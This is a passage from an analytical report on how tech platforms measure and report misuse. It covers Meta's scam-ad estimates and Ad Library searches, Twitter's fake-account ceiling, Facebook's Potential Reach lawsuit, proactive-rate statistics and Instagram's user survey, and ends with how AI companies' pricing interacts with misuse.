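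The Chinese estimates may be too high for the same reasons as the 10.1%. But if Meta measured all three shares the same way, too broad a definition would inflate each of them, so it could not easily explain the fall from 19% to 9% or the rise to 16%. The fall suggests that the amount of fraud depended heavily on Meta's effort. At 2024 revenue, it is worth about $1.8 billion a year, before counting any ads that replaced the banned ones.

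Meta responded to the report by saying that it had removed or rejected more than 46 million ads from Chinese resellers in 18 months, and that it had itself detected more than 99% of the reseller accounts found to be breaking its fraud policies (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). Like Facebook's 97% figure for hate speech, the 99% excludes violations that nobody found. Rob Leathern, a former head of business integrity at Meta, told Lazarus that a company could measure each partner's violation rate and drop partners that repeatedly exceeded a threshold.

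### What regulators could find

Meta runs a public database, the Ad Library, where anyone can search for ads on its apps. In 2024 it realised that Japanese regulators were using keyword searches there to judge how well it dealt with scams, and it feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan were using to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

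Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the ads from its apps as well as from the library. He added that when fewer scam ads appear in the library, there are fewer on the platform. This is true of the ads Meta deleted, but regulators can then learn little about the rest from their searches. Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' keywords find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the regulators find none, so scam ads appear to have fallen by 100% when they have fallen by 5%.

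Meta's staff described their aim in similar terms, as managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads, and wrote that they wanted to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". They reported finding fewer than 100 ads in the final week and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rules Meta had feared. Meta then compiled lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for.

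Meta also changed the ad library. Searches now show only active ads by default, which leaves out those Meta has already blocked, and when an ad appears in a new search, Meta's systems check it again for violations. These repeat checks remove some real scams, but only after someone's search has turned them up. To estimate how common scam ads are, a regulator would need a random sample of all ads, preferably weighted by how often people saw them.

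National figures can also improve when the harm moves abroad. Taiwan made platforms verify all advertisers, and Meta's tests showed that verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. But Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often to users elsewhere, so Meta recovered much of the revenue, and staff recognised that the harm moved too. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs credited its stricter rules with reducing investment scam ads by 96% and identity impersonation by 94%. These figures do not necessarily conflict with Meta's, because they cover particular kinds of scam and a longer period in which Taiwan also introduced its own AI scanning and a reporting portal.

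Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue if it blocked those who remained unverified. In 2024, it decided to verify every advertiser only where the law required it. It has since expanded verification and set a goal of earning 90% of ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70% (Meta, 2026). Meta says the remaining 10% will come from low-risk businesses such as ice cream shops. Based on 2024 revenue, almost all of it from ads, that 10% would be about $16 billion a year, so the program's effectiveness depends heavily on how well Meta judges risk.

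### Internal estimates and public figures

In reply to the first Reuters report, Stone said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025 and had cut user reports of scam ads by 58% in 18 months. These figures and the internal estimates could all be correct, because they measure different things.

| Figure | Published by Meta? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1% of 2024 revenue | No | Projected income from scams and banned goods |
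| 15 billion a day | No | Users' exposure to higher-risk scam ads |
| 134 million removed | Yes | Enforcement |
| 58% fewer reports | Yes | Change in how often users reported scam ads |

The number of removals doesn't measure how many people saw the ads. Meta may remove one ad before anyone sees it and another after a million people have. Like any enforcement count, the number of removals can also rise simply because scammers submit more ads.

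The 58% fall in user reports is better evidence, because the reports come from people who saw the ads, and it may well reflect a real improvement. But reports would also fall if users stopped bothering to complain, or if the remaining scams were more convincing. The total can also hide changes within it. During roughly the same 18 months, the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from banned ads fell by half and then rose most of the way back.

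In March 2026, Meta began including scams in its regular integrity reports and promised more comprehensive data later. It said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The March report gave prevalence figures for nudity and violence but not for scam ads, and the main findings Meta published for the first half of 2026 did the same.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, preliminarily found that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that there were millions of these ads and that people in the EU saw them billions of times. The Commission also found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the risk was. Meta can contest the findings before the Commission makes a final decision.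 According to Morningstar's *EU Warns Meta Platforms Over Facebook, Instagram Scam Ads* (2026), Meta "firmly rejects" the findings and again cited the 159 million ads it had removed in its defense.

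## Bots and duplicates in user and audience counts

Fake accounts inflate user counts, which matter a great deal to a social network's investors. Twitter's *Q4 and Fiscal Year 2020 Letter to Shareholders* (2021) starts with a user count of 192 million, up 27% in a year, before giving revenue of $1.29 billion, up 28%. Twitter (now X) called the user count monetizable daily active usage, or mDAU. It covered accounts that logged in on a given day and that Twitter believed it could earn money from, mainly by showing them ads. The definition, as The Information quoted it, included "people, organizations, or other accounts", so someone who used three accounts in a day could count three times.

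Twitter's count had grown by 5 million since the previous quarter, to 192 million. Twitter usually estimated that fewer than 5% of the accounts it counted were fake. Five percent of 192 million is 9.6 million, so the count could have included more fake accounts than users added that quarter.

### Twitter's 5% ceiling

In spring 2022 Twitter's board agreed to sell the company to Elon Musk for $54.20 a share. On May 2 Twitter estimated in a regulatory filing that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its monetizable daily active users (mDAU) in the first quarter, according to The Star's *Twitter estimates spam, fake accounts comprise less than 5% of users* (2022). Twitter had 229 million such users, so up to about 11.5 million could have been fake.

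Twitter's staff made the estimate by reviewing a sample of accounts and deciding which were fake. If they checked 1,000 random accounts and labeled 40 as fake, the estimate would be 4%, but chance alone could put the true share between about 2.8% and 5.2%. Checking 10,000 accounts would narrow that range to between 3.6% and 4.4%. But if the reviewers recognized only half of the fake accounts they saw, the true share would be 8%, and a bigger sample wouldn't reveal the error. The reviewers' judgment therefore matters more than the sample size, and Twitter never had to show outsiders how good that judgment was.

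Twitter had given the same ceiling in 2013, when it first sold shares to the public. It estimated that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its monthly users and said it had applied "significant judgment". Business Insider's *Twitter Admits 5% Of Its 'Users' Are Fake* treated the ceiling as the estimate and reported 10.75 million fake users. By 2022 Twitter applied the percentage to mDAU instead of monthly users, but kept the ceiling at 5%. An investor could not have told whether the share had stayed steady or risen from 1% to 4.9%. On 229 million accounts, that is the difference between 2.3 million fakes and 11.2 million.

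People were also confused about which accounts the 5% covered. Twitter excluded accounts it had identified as spam from its count of 229 million, and the 5% referred to fakes it had missed, which were still in that count. The Information, however, described the 229 million as the accounts left after Twitter had removed the fake ones.

### Bots that Twitter left out

Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, made a whistleblower complaint that became public in August 2022, when Musk was trying to get out of buying the company. Musk argued that Twitter had misled investors about bots (accounts run by software), and he thought mDAU contained far more fake accounts than Twitter admitted. Zatko's claim was different, though many reports treated it as support for Musk. He did not dispute Twitter's 5% figure. Columbia Journalism Review explained that he objected to Twitter not discussing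 how many fake accounts there were outside mDAU.

In passages that Vice published, Zatko's lawyers wrote that "many millions of active accounts" were not in mDAU, either because they were spam bots or because Twitter did not think it could make money from them. Suppose 300 million accounts are active on a given day. Twitter leaves out 60 million, including 40 million bots, and reports the other 240 million as mDAU. If 9.6 million of those are fake, Twitter can correctly report that 4% of its mDAU is fake, although bots and other fakes total 49.6 million, or about 16.5% of all accounts active that day.

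The 4% is the more useful number for an advertiser, because Twitter doesn't count the excluded accounts as part of the audience it sells. But it is of little use to someone who wants to know how many of the accounts replying to them are real, because the excluded bots can still post, send scam messages and make a topic look popular.

Zatko's lawyers also said that Twitter's executives had a reason to keep bots out of mDAU. Bots don't buy things, so if mDAU contained many of them, advertisers would conclude that their ads were less effective. This makes Twitter's 5% somewhat more believable. But executives could also earn bonuses of more than $10 million, and Michigan Public (2022) reported Zatko's claim that these rewarded user growth and not finding bots. Keeping a borderline account in the count helped executives earn the bonus, and nobody gained from finding out how many bots the whole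 service had.

Fortune (2022) reported that Zatko came to believe Twitter had "no appetite to properly measure the prevalence of bots", partly because the true number could hurt the company's value and image if it became public. His lawyers called this "deliberate ignorance". A Twitter spokesperson told Good Morning America that his allegations and their timing "appear designed to capture attention and inflict harm on Twitter". Zatko's account of what executives wanted is one insider's testimony and includes no figure for the bots outside mDAU.

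### Why outsiders get different answers

Musk published some of his analysis, which estimated that a third of accounts were fake. Out of 229 million users, that would be about 76 million, more than six times Twitter's ceiling. Outside researchers had also produced higher estimates than Twitter's. In written questions that Twitter (2018) answered for the Senate Intelligence Committee, Senator Mark Warner cited estimates that up to 15% of accounts, or 48 million, were automated bots. Twitter replied that it welcomed researchers' input and was working to refine its tools.

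Part of the gap comes from counting different things. If 48 million accounts are 15% of the total, the total is 320 million, far more than the 229 million in mDAU. "Automated" also differs from "false or spam". An account that posts earthquake alerts is automated but harmless, and a person can run a spam account by hand. Outsiders also mostly see accounts that post, while many real people only read. If a service has 90 million real readers who never post, 8 million real people who do, and 2 million bots that post, bots are 2% of its users but 20% of the accounts a researcher would find by collecting posts.

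False alarms can account for the rest of the gap, as they can with any rare harm. How much they add depends on the false-positive rate, the share of genuine accounts that a detector wrongly flags as bots:

share flagged = bots × recall + genuine accounts × false-positive rate

In the table, bots are always 5% of accounts and the detector always catches 90% of them. Only the false-positive rate changes.

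| False-positive rate | Bots caught | Genuine accounts flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.95% | 5.45% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 28.5% | 33% |

Even if Twitter's ceiling was right, a tool that wrongly flags one genuine account in ten would produce an estimate close to the 15% that Warner cited, and one that wrongly flags three in ten would produce Musk's third. Either estimate could still be right, but neither is evidence against Twitter's without a reliable error rate.

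The correction for known error rates is:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 14% of accounts, and its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate 10%, the true share is (14 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 5%. This estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate is really 8%, the true share is 7.3%, and if it is 12%, the true share is 2.6%. To measure the rate that precisely, researchers would need a large set of accounts that they knew were genuine and that resembled the service's users as a whole. Google's staff had the same problem with clicks in 2006. Outsiders also lack much of the private information, such as the device or network behind an account, that could help settle doubtful cases. Twitter had that information but also had an interest in the result.

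Musk also had an interest in the bot count, since a high one would have helped him abandon his deal to buy Twitter. Fortune reported that a message from May 8, 2022 showed him having second thoughts because of economic risks, not bots. It also reported that the Delaware court hearing the case seemed doubtful about his argument. Musk bought Twitter that October without a trial, and the court never decided how many Twitter users were fake.

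### Facebook's Potential Reach

When a business set up an ad on Facebook or Instagram, it chose an audience, such as women over 40 in Ohio. Meta's software then showed it a number called Potential Reach, which Meta described as an estimate of "how many people your ad could potentially reach". But the number was a count of accounts. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), there were always more accounts than people, because some people have several accounts, some accounts belong to businesses or clubs, and some are fake. Meta tried to narrow the gap by removing fake and duplicate accounts and counting only accounts that had been shown an ad in the previous 30 days.

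Outsiders found the problem by comparing Meta's numbers with the population. The Video Advertising Bureau, an industry organization, reported that in every US state, Facebook's audience estimates exceeded the number of residents, according to MediaPost's *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid*. This check needs no access to a company's data and, unlike bot detection, doesn't require anyone to decide which accounts are fake. But it only catches large errors. If 600,000 of a city's million residents use Facebook, Meta could overstate its audience there by 66% without exceeding the population.

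Danielle Singer, a business owner, drew on the report in a 2018 lawsuit against Facebook. Singer later dropped out, and two other advertisers took over the case. DZ Reserve, an online retailer, had spent more than $1 million on 740 ad campaigns, and Cain Maxwell, who sold firearm mounts, had spent about $379 on 11. They allege that the inflated numbers led advertisers to buy more ads and pay more for them.

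Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025) quotes internal Meta messages that the advertisers' lawyers obtained. It selects the ones that help their case, so Meta might be able to explain some of them more favorably. Meta called Potential Reach "arguably the single most important number" on the screen where advertisers create ads. Alex Schultz, its vice president of analytics, wrote that fake and duplicate accounts made up more than 10% of its overall count of people, so "there must be at least that much error in our metrics" for reach. When staff considered a model that would have reduced the inflation, others successfully objected that it would badly hurt revenue. The product manager for Potential Reach responded that this was "revenue we should have never made" because it was "based on wrong data".

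Staff also suggested telling advertisers that the number measured accounts, not people. The chief revenue officer resisted, arguing that a "people-based narrative" was key to what Meta was selling. The lawyers say Meta had added tools to its code that would have filtered out many fake and duplicate accounts, but never switched them on.

Estimates of the error vary widely even on the advertisers' side. Cohen Milstein's page about the case, *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, puts the possible overstatement at 200% to 400%. In its example, Potential Reach for 18- to 34-year-olds in Chicago was about four times the number who had Facebook accounts. For the trial, the advertisers' statistics expert used rates from Meta's own documents and calculated an average overstatement of about 50% worldwide and 35% to 50% in the United States. The firm based its higher figures on public research and its own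 analysis before it had those documents, and Chicago may have been an extreme case.

### Whether the inflation cost advertisers money

Meta argues that Potential Reach was labeled as an estimate, that advertisers did not use it to set their budgets, and that it did not harm them because they paid only for clicks or for ads shown to people. An inflated audience figure differs in this way from click fraud, in which advertisers are billed for fake clicks.

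The advertisers answer that inflated Potential Reach figures raised prices for everyone. Suppose ten advertisers, each with a budget of $1,000, compete for a million showings. Together they spend $10,000, or $10 per thousand showings. If Meta overstates their audiences and nine of them respond by raising their budgets by 10%, total spending rises to $10,900 and the price to $10.90 per thousand. The tenth advertiser ignored Potential Reach, but its $1,000 now buys about 91,700 showings instead of 100,000. If every advertiser knew how inflated the audience was, the effect would presumably cancel out, as it does with known click fraud.

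How much prices rose depends on how many advertisers relied on the number. An experienced advertiser can adjust its budget based on its sales, so an inflated count may affect it only at the start. Meta's staff seem to have thought the effect was real. In one of the messages, an employee wrote that if Meta had overstated the number of real people in some groups, "there is no question that impacted budget allocations".

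The lawyers claim that 11 million advertisers overpaid by billions of dollars. The title of MarTech's *Meta asks court to intervene in $7 billion lawsuit* puts the figure at $7 billion, which would be about $640 per advertiser. Few businesses would sue Meta over $640, so in practice the claim depends on whether advertisers can sue as a group.

Meta tried to prevent a class action by arguing that the gap between accounts and people was different for every campaign. In March 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument two to one. It held that the alleged misrepresentation was calling a count of accounts a count of "people", which Meta did for every advertiser whatever the size of the gap. The dissenting judge thought too many of the questions would have different answers for different advertisers. The decision let the case go ahead as a class action but did not settle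 whether Meta had committed fraud.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in January 2025, and the trial was due to start on October 14. In August, Meta asked the judge, James Donato, to send most of the advertisers to individual arbitration under a clause it had added to its terms in 2018. Donato canceled the trial date a week before the trial was due to start. Cohen Milstein attributes the cancellation to an appeal by Meta, but a footnote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Arbitration* (2025) attributes it to the federal government shutdown, during which Donato doubted that a jury trial could be sustained.

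In that order, dated December 2, 2025, Donato refused to send the advertisers to arbitration. Meta had mentioned arbitration only once in seven years, and he accused the company of "gamesmanship". Meta appealed again, and by spring 2026 both sides had filed their arguments, but the appeals court had not set a hearing. In late November 2026, more than eight years after Singer sued, Donato's order was still the last ruling on Cohen Milstein's list.

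### What Meta tells investors

Meta counts users more carefully for investors than it did for Potential Reach. Its main user metric, daily active people, is meant to count each person once, however many accounts they have on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Software links accounts that seem to belong to the same person, using clues such as shared devices and similar names, and Meta checks the results against user surveys. Meta estimates the margin of error at about 3%, which is about 107 million people either way on the 3.58 billion daily people it reported for December 2025 (Meta, 2026). It also tells investors it generally won't correct past figures for errors smaller than this margin.

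Some of the 3.58 billion are not real users. Meta estimates the share that consists solely of "violating" accounts, meaning accounts it believes are intended for bots, spam or other breaches of its terms. This excludes anyone who also has an ordinary account. Suppose ten spammers run 50 fake accounts each, and nine of them also have an ordinary account for their friends. If Meta links all the accounts correctly, it counts ten people and includes only one of them in the estimate, although there are 500 fake accounts. This is a reasonable way to check a count of people, but a poor measure of how many fake accounts other users come across.

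Meta's *Annual Report 2024* put the share at less than 3%. A year later the company raised the ceiling to 5%, or up to 179 million of its daily active people. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) attributes the increase to changes in method, namely better detection of violations and the use of each account's most recent activity. If those changes explain the whole increase, the earlier estimate was too low by Meta's current standard. The size of the correction is unclear because Meta gives only ceilings. The share could have gone from 2.9% to 3.1%, or from 1% to 4.9%. Meta's reviewers also see less of what happens on WhatsApp because it is encrypted.

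### Honest mistakes and slow corrections

Counting accounts as people could easily have begun as an honest shortcut, because a company can count accounts exactly but has to guess which ones belong to the same person. The practice is harder to defend once staff have pointed out the problem. The advertisers allege that Facebook employees knew of complaints about Potential Reach from September 2015, and their lawyers say the misconduct lasted from that year until October 2021. If the messages mean what they appear to mean, Meta's staff found the error before the lawsuit, and the company left the number unchanged because a correct one would have brought in less money. Google's managers also weighed the lost revenue before they stopped charging for double-clicks.

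Meta raised its upper estimate of violating accounts without a lawsuit, apparently within a year of publishing the lower one. But it could do so without lowering the number that investors watch most closely, because violating accounts are part of the 3.58 billion. Correcting Potential Reach would have lowered a number that advertisers saw every time they bought an ad.

Twitter's 5% ceiling is a different case because no one has shown that it was wrong. It may have been accurate throughout, and Zatko, who had worked there and had no wish to protect the company, did not challenge it. He complained about a number that Twitter never published, which would have covered bots outside mDAU. No buyer had a strong reason to demand that number, because advertisers were not paying to reach those bots and Musk's legal argument was about the accounts inside mDAU.

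## Choosing which harm to report

An accurate misuse figure can still mislead people if it measures something other than what they want to know. Meta's Community Standards Enforcement Reports give several figures for posts that break the rules of Facebook and Instagram, and one that Meta's executives have often quoted is the proactive rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines it as:

proactive rate = items Meta found and acted on before users reported them ÷ all items Meta acted on

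Suppose 2,000 posts break a company's rules and the company removes 100 of them, 97 that its software found and 3 that users reported. Its proactive rate, the share of removed posts that its software found, is 97%. Its removal rate, the share of all rule-breaking posts that it removes, is 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5%. The 1,900 posts it leaves up don't affect its proactive rate, just as the hate speech Facebook leaves up doesn't affect Facebook's 97%.

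The proactive rate can rise because a company does less. If this company stopped reading user reports, it would remove only the 97 posts its software found. Its proactive rate would rise to 100% while its removal rate fell to 4.85%. Something similar may have happened at Facebook in about 2019, when it cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech. Gizmodo reported employees' claims that this inflated the apparent success of Facebook's software in public statistics.

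Spammers can also raise the proactive rate. Meta gives the example of an attack in which they share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If Meta normally acted on a million posts and found 700,000 of them itself, catching the whole attack would raise the rate from 70% to 97%, even if its software had not improved.

### The hate speech estimates

Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes several internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. In one, staff estimated that Facebook deleted less than 5% of the hate speech on the platform, though more rigorous estimates had come closer to 3%. For violence and incitement, they put the share at about 0.6%. Another memo's writer thought Facebook acted on about 2% of hate speech and would struggle to exceed 10% to 20% without a major change in strategy.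 In 2020, Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech, meaning the share of the content it acted on that it found before users reported it, was about 95%.

Many people mistook the proactive rate for the removal rate. Kissane quotes a report in Ars Technica that algorithms caught about 95% of hate speech on Facebook before anyone could report it. Mark Zuckerberg also confused the two. In April 2018 he told senators that Facebook's software was the first to flag 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content "that we take down". The next day he told a House committee that it could identify and take down 99% of such content "in our system", a far stronger claim. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported his later testimony that Facebook removes 94% of the hate speech it finds, which reverses the definition, since Facebook's software found about 94% of the hate speech the company removed.

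Haugen's lawyers wrote that Facebook's records proved its statements false. An opinion piece in WIRED, *Facebook Hides Its Hate Speech Problem*, pointed out that the lawyers were wrong, because a company can find 95% of the hate speech it removes and still remove very little.

The leaked estimates also need careful reading, because sources describe them differently. One memo describes a share of the hate speech posted, but ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* describes the 3% to 5% as a share of hate speech views. The two shares could differ widely, because a few posts may attract most of the views. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the percentages covered only posts removed by AI and left out other measures, such as showing a post to fewer people.

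### Meta's case for prevalence

Haugen told CBS News that Facebook "picks metrics that are in its own benefit". Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied that people should judge the company by prevalence, which for hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05% of views. He said Facebook could still limit how many people saw a post when it was not confident enough to delete it.

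This is a reasonable defence. Suppose the 1,900 posts left up in the example get ten views each, or 19,000 of the 38 million views on the service. Prevalence is then 0.05%. If the company halves the audience for those posts, prevalence falls to 0.025%, although the proactive rate and the removal rate stay the same. But the company could also halve prevalence by getting people to look at twice as many harmless posts. Users would then see as much hate speech as before, and the company would have more space to sell ads.

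Meta measures prevalence by sampling views, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post seen once. For some violations, it samples more heavily where it expects to find them, such as in Groups. Reviewers then label the whole post, even if the viewer saw only part of it. Sometimes two reviewers label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement.

Measured prevalence still depends on the reviewers who label the samples. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to better training and a new review process. If that is the whole explanation, its reviewers had previously missed about a third of the violating views in their samples.

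Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) recommends prevalence, the percentage of views that are of harmful posts, as the best answer to "How safe is the platform?" But prevalence does not show how many people see harmful posts, or how often. When Facebook first published a figure for hate speech, 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, calculated that this could mean as many as 10 billion views a week. It also objected that the average does not show how unevenly people are exposed, because Facebook's algorithms can show more hate speech to people who already look for it, according to Fortune (2020).

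The accounting firm EY later reviewed Meta's figures, but Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) concerns how the company prepares and calculates them. Correct calculations would not show that Meta chose the most useful figures to report.

### What Instagram users reported

Instagram also surveyed its users. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook who returned as a consultant in 2019, worked on the survey, called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, it ran from June 27 to July 8, 2021, with a random sample of almost 240,000 users. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reports 270,000 responses.

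Slides by Instagram's researchers, later an exhibit in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, list 22 issues. Each respondent answered questions about five of them, chosen at random. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Respondents could answer that this had happened in the last seven days, had happened earlier, or had not happened.

Overall, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about in the past week. The share was 54.1% among 13- to 15-year-olds and 57.3% among 16- and 17-year-olds, but only 31.2% among people aged 45 or over. These totals are a poor measure of harm because the 22 issues include seeing too many ads and having the app freeze. They also understate how many people experienced at least one of the 22 issues, since nobody answered about all of them.

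The results for single issues are more useful. The Wall Street Journal's *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) reported that 13% of users under 16 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. In the same week, 26% had seen hostility toward someone over race, religion or identity, and more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after viewing others' posts.

In October 2021, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg about the survey and gave a higher figure for unwanted advances, 24.4%. Béjar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, explains that this percentage covered only teenagers who had reported a bad experience. Since 54.1% of the age group had done so, the share of the whole group is about 24.4% × 54.1%, or 13.2%. The higher figure is accurate, but few readers would have guessed that it left out teenagers who reported no bad experience.

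Béjar also told Zuckerberg that only 1% of people who had a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram took down the content in 2% of the reported cases. That is two removals for every 10,000 people with a bad experience. Some of the unreported experiences, such as seeing too many ads, weren't worth reporting, but a company that relied on user reports would still miss a great deal of harm.

### Why both figures can be right

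A post that makes up a tiny share of views can still reach many people, because each person sees so many posts. If a share p of views is harmful and someone sees n posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one harmful post is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses a prevalence of 0.05% and assumes that harmful posts are spread evenly.

| Posts seen in a week | Chance of seeing at least one harmful post |
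|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 92% |

Harmful posts are probably not spread evenly among users. If prevalence is 0.05% and everyone sees 1,000 posts a week, users see an average of 0.5 harmful posts each. Prevalence would be the same whether half of users saw one each, or 2% saw 25 each and the rest saw none. A survey of users can distinguish between these cases.

The survey also covered places that Meta's prevalence figures leave out, including direct messages. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% said they had received them in direct messages.

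The two measures also define harm differently. Prevalence covers only posts that break Meta's rules, whereas users answering the survey decided for themselves what bothered them. When Béjar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars on Instagram, someone commented, "Get back to the kitchen." It upset her deeply, but Béjar thought it was not even close to breaking the rules. He told Zuckerberg that the company did not know what share of the content that people experienced as harassment or racism broke its rules. Without that figure, nobody could tell how much of the gap between the two measures came from narrow rules and how much from exposure.

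### The limits of a survey

Stone responded that the survey behind the 13% covered users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance. Two teenagers could therefore have received the same message and answered differently. People also misremember dates, and when asked only about the past week, they tend to include earlier experiences. An older Facebook survey had offered "more than 7 days ago" as an answer for this reason. BEEF used the same answers, which should have reduced the error but not removed it.

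Age was the last question, so the researchers knew it for only the 67.5% of people who finished. The percentages for teenagers would be too high if those with bad experiences were more willing to finish, and percentages would be too low if the worst experiences had already driven people off Instagram. Surveys also miss harm that people do not recognize. One BEEF question was whether users had seen anything false or misleading, and someone who believed a false post would answer no.

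A survey can test whether safety work makes a difference that users notice. Instagram compared survey answers from ordinary users with those from a holdout group, from which it had withheld recent changes. Ordinary users reported seeing fewer disturbing images and having less trouble posting, but more of them worried about their privacy. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on the other issues that both groups answered questions about. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, so any effect on bullying, for example, was probably small.

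### If the company stopped looking

Readers need a misuse figure's numerator, denominator and time period to interpret it. The period matters a lot for surveys. If 13% of teenagers receive an unwanted advance in a given week, the share over a year could still be 13% if the same teenagers receive them every week, or nearly 100% if different ones do. Prevalence, the share of views that are of harmful content, doesn't grow like this because a longer period adds harmless views as well as harmful ones.

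Another useful test is to ask what would happen to the figure if the company stopped looking for harm. The table shows the results for the company that removes 100 of 2,000 posts, assuming it keeps measuring prevalence and surveying its users.

| Figure | Now | Detection software switched off | User reports ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 100 | 3 | 97 |
| Proactive rate | 97% | 0% | 100% |
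| Removal rate | 5% | 0.15% | 4.85% |
| Prevalence | 0.05% | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Users reporting a bad experience | 20% | Probably higher | Probably higher |

Someone who saw only the number of removals could take the drop from 100 to 3 as good news.

Meta made a change of this kind in January 2025, when it limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations and began to rely more on user reports. The number of Facebook posts it acted on for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Social Media Today reported that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment fell by 20% over three quarters. The prevalence of violent content and harassment rose slightly, as one would expect if Meta was missing more of it.

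The Center for Countering Digital Hate has since reported a much larger change. It found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* says that Meta reported steady prevalence in most areas for the first half of 2026 and rejects the claim that its new approach led to more antisemitic content. The Center and Meta could both be right, because the Center counted comments and Meta estimates a share of views. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025, so it no longer counts some posts that it would once have called violations.

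News outlets still report proactive rates. For example, *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (The New Indian Express, October 2026) reported that Meta had acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in six months and had detected more than 97% of them proactively.

Meta's figures for scam ads are of the same two kinds, and no platform publishes how common scams are, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. Scam ads are harder to label than nudity because a reviewer often can't tell from an ad whether the seller is honest. But Meta's staff had already estimated how many higher-risk scam ads users saw each day, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why Meta hasn't published an estimate.

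## Where misuse earns AI companies money and where it costs them

Meta earns money from scam ads, but an AI company may earn nothing from one more harmful conversation, or even lose money on it. That depends on how the company charges for its product.

### One more harmful conversation

With a flat subscription, an extra conversation of any kind adds computing costs but no revenue, because the user has already paid. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, uses $10 worth of computing, and then has one more conversation that costs the company 5 cents. The company loses the 5 cents unless the conversation makes the subscriber more likely to renew. An increase of half a percentage point would cover the loss, since 0.5% of next month's $10 profit is 5 cents. Even if the company loses a little on each harmful conversation, it still profits from keeping a harmful user. If it catches this subscriber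 writing scam messages and bans them, it loses $10 a month in profit.

Developers usually pay for the amount of text their software exchanges with a model, so harmful requests bring in revenue just as harmless ones do. When the fraudster pays, the AI company earns money from misuse, as an advertising platform does from scam ads. But if the fraudster uses a stolen API key, the company bills the key's owner, who may dispute the charge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A company that sorted misuse by account would have attributed those attacks to the key's owner.

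Free use costs an AI company money, but it can also raise the company's user count. When OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported the company's revenue in January 2026, she also reported record numbers of daily and weekly users, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion In 2025*. A fraudster with many free accounts can inflate such counts, as on social networks. Banning those accounts would lower the count but save money on computing.

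Advertising lets a company earn money from free conversations too. OpenAI announced that month that it would show ads in ChatGPT to some US users, and Sacra, an investment research firm, puts OpenAI's ad sales at $1 billion a year as of August 2026. That is about 2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Media reports had put annualized revenue at $70 billion, but in October *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave a figure about $20 billion lower. The $70 billion was an unaudited headline figure, and the error was unrelated to misuse.

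AI companies that show ads in their chatbots face the same problem as Meta, since scammers may buy ads and users who talk for hours may see more ads. Other advertisers may not want to appear beside abusive conversations, which gives the company some reason to find and stop those conversations.

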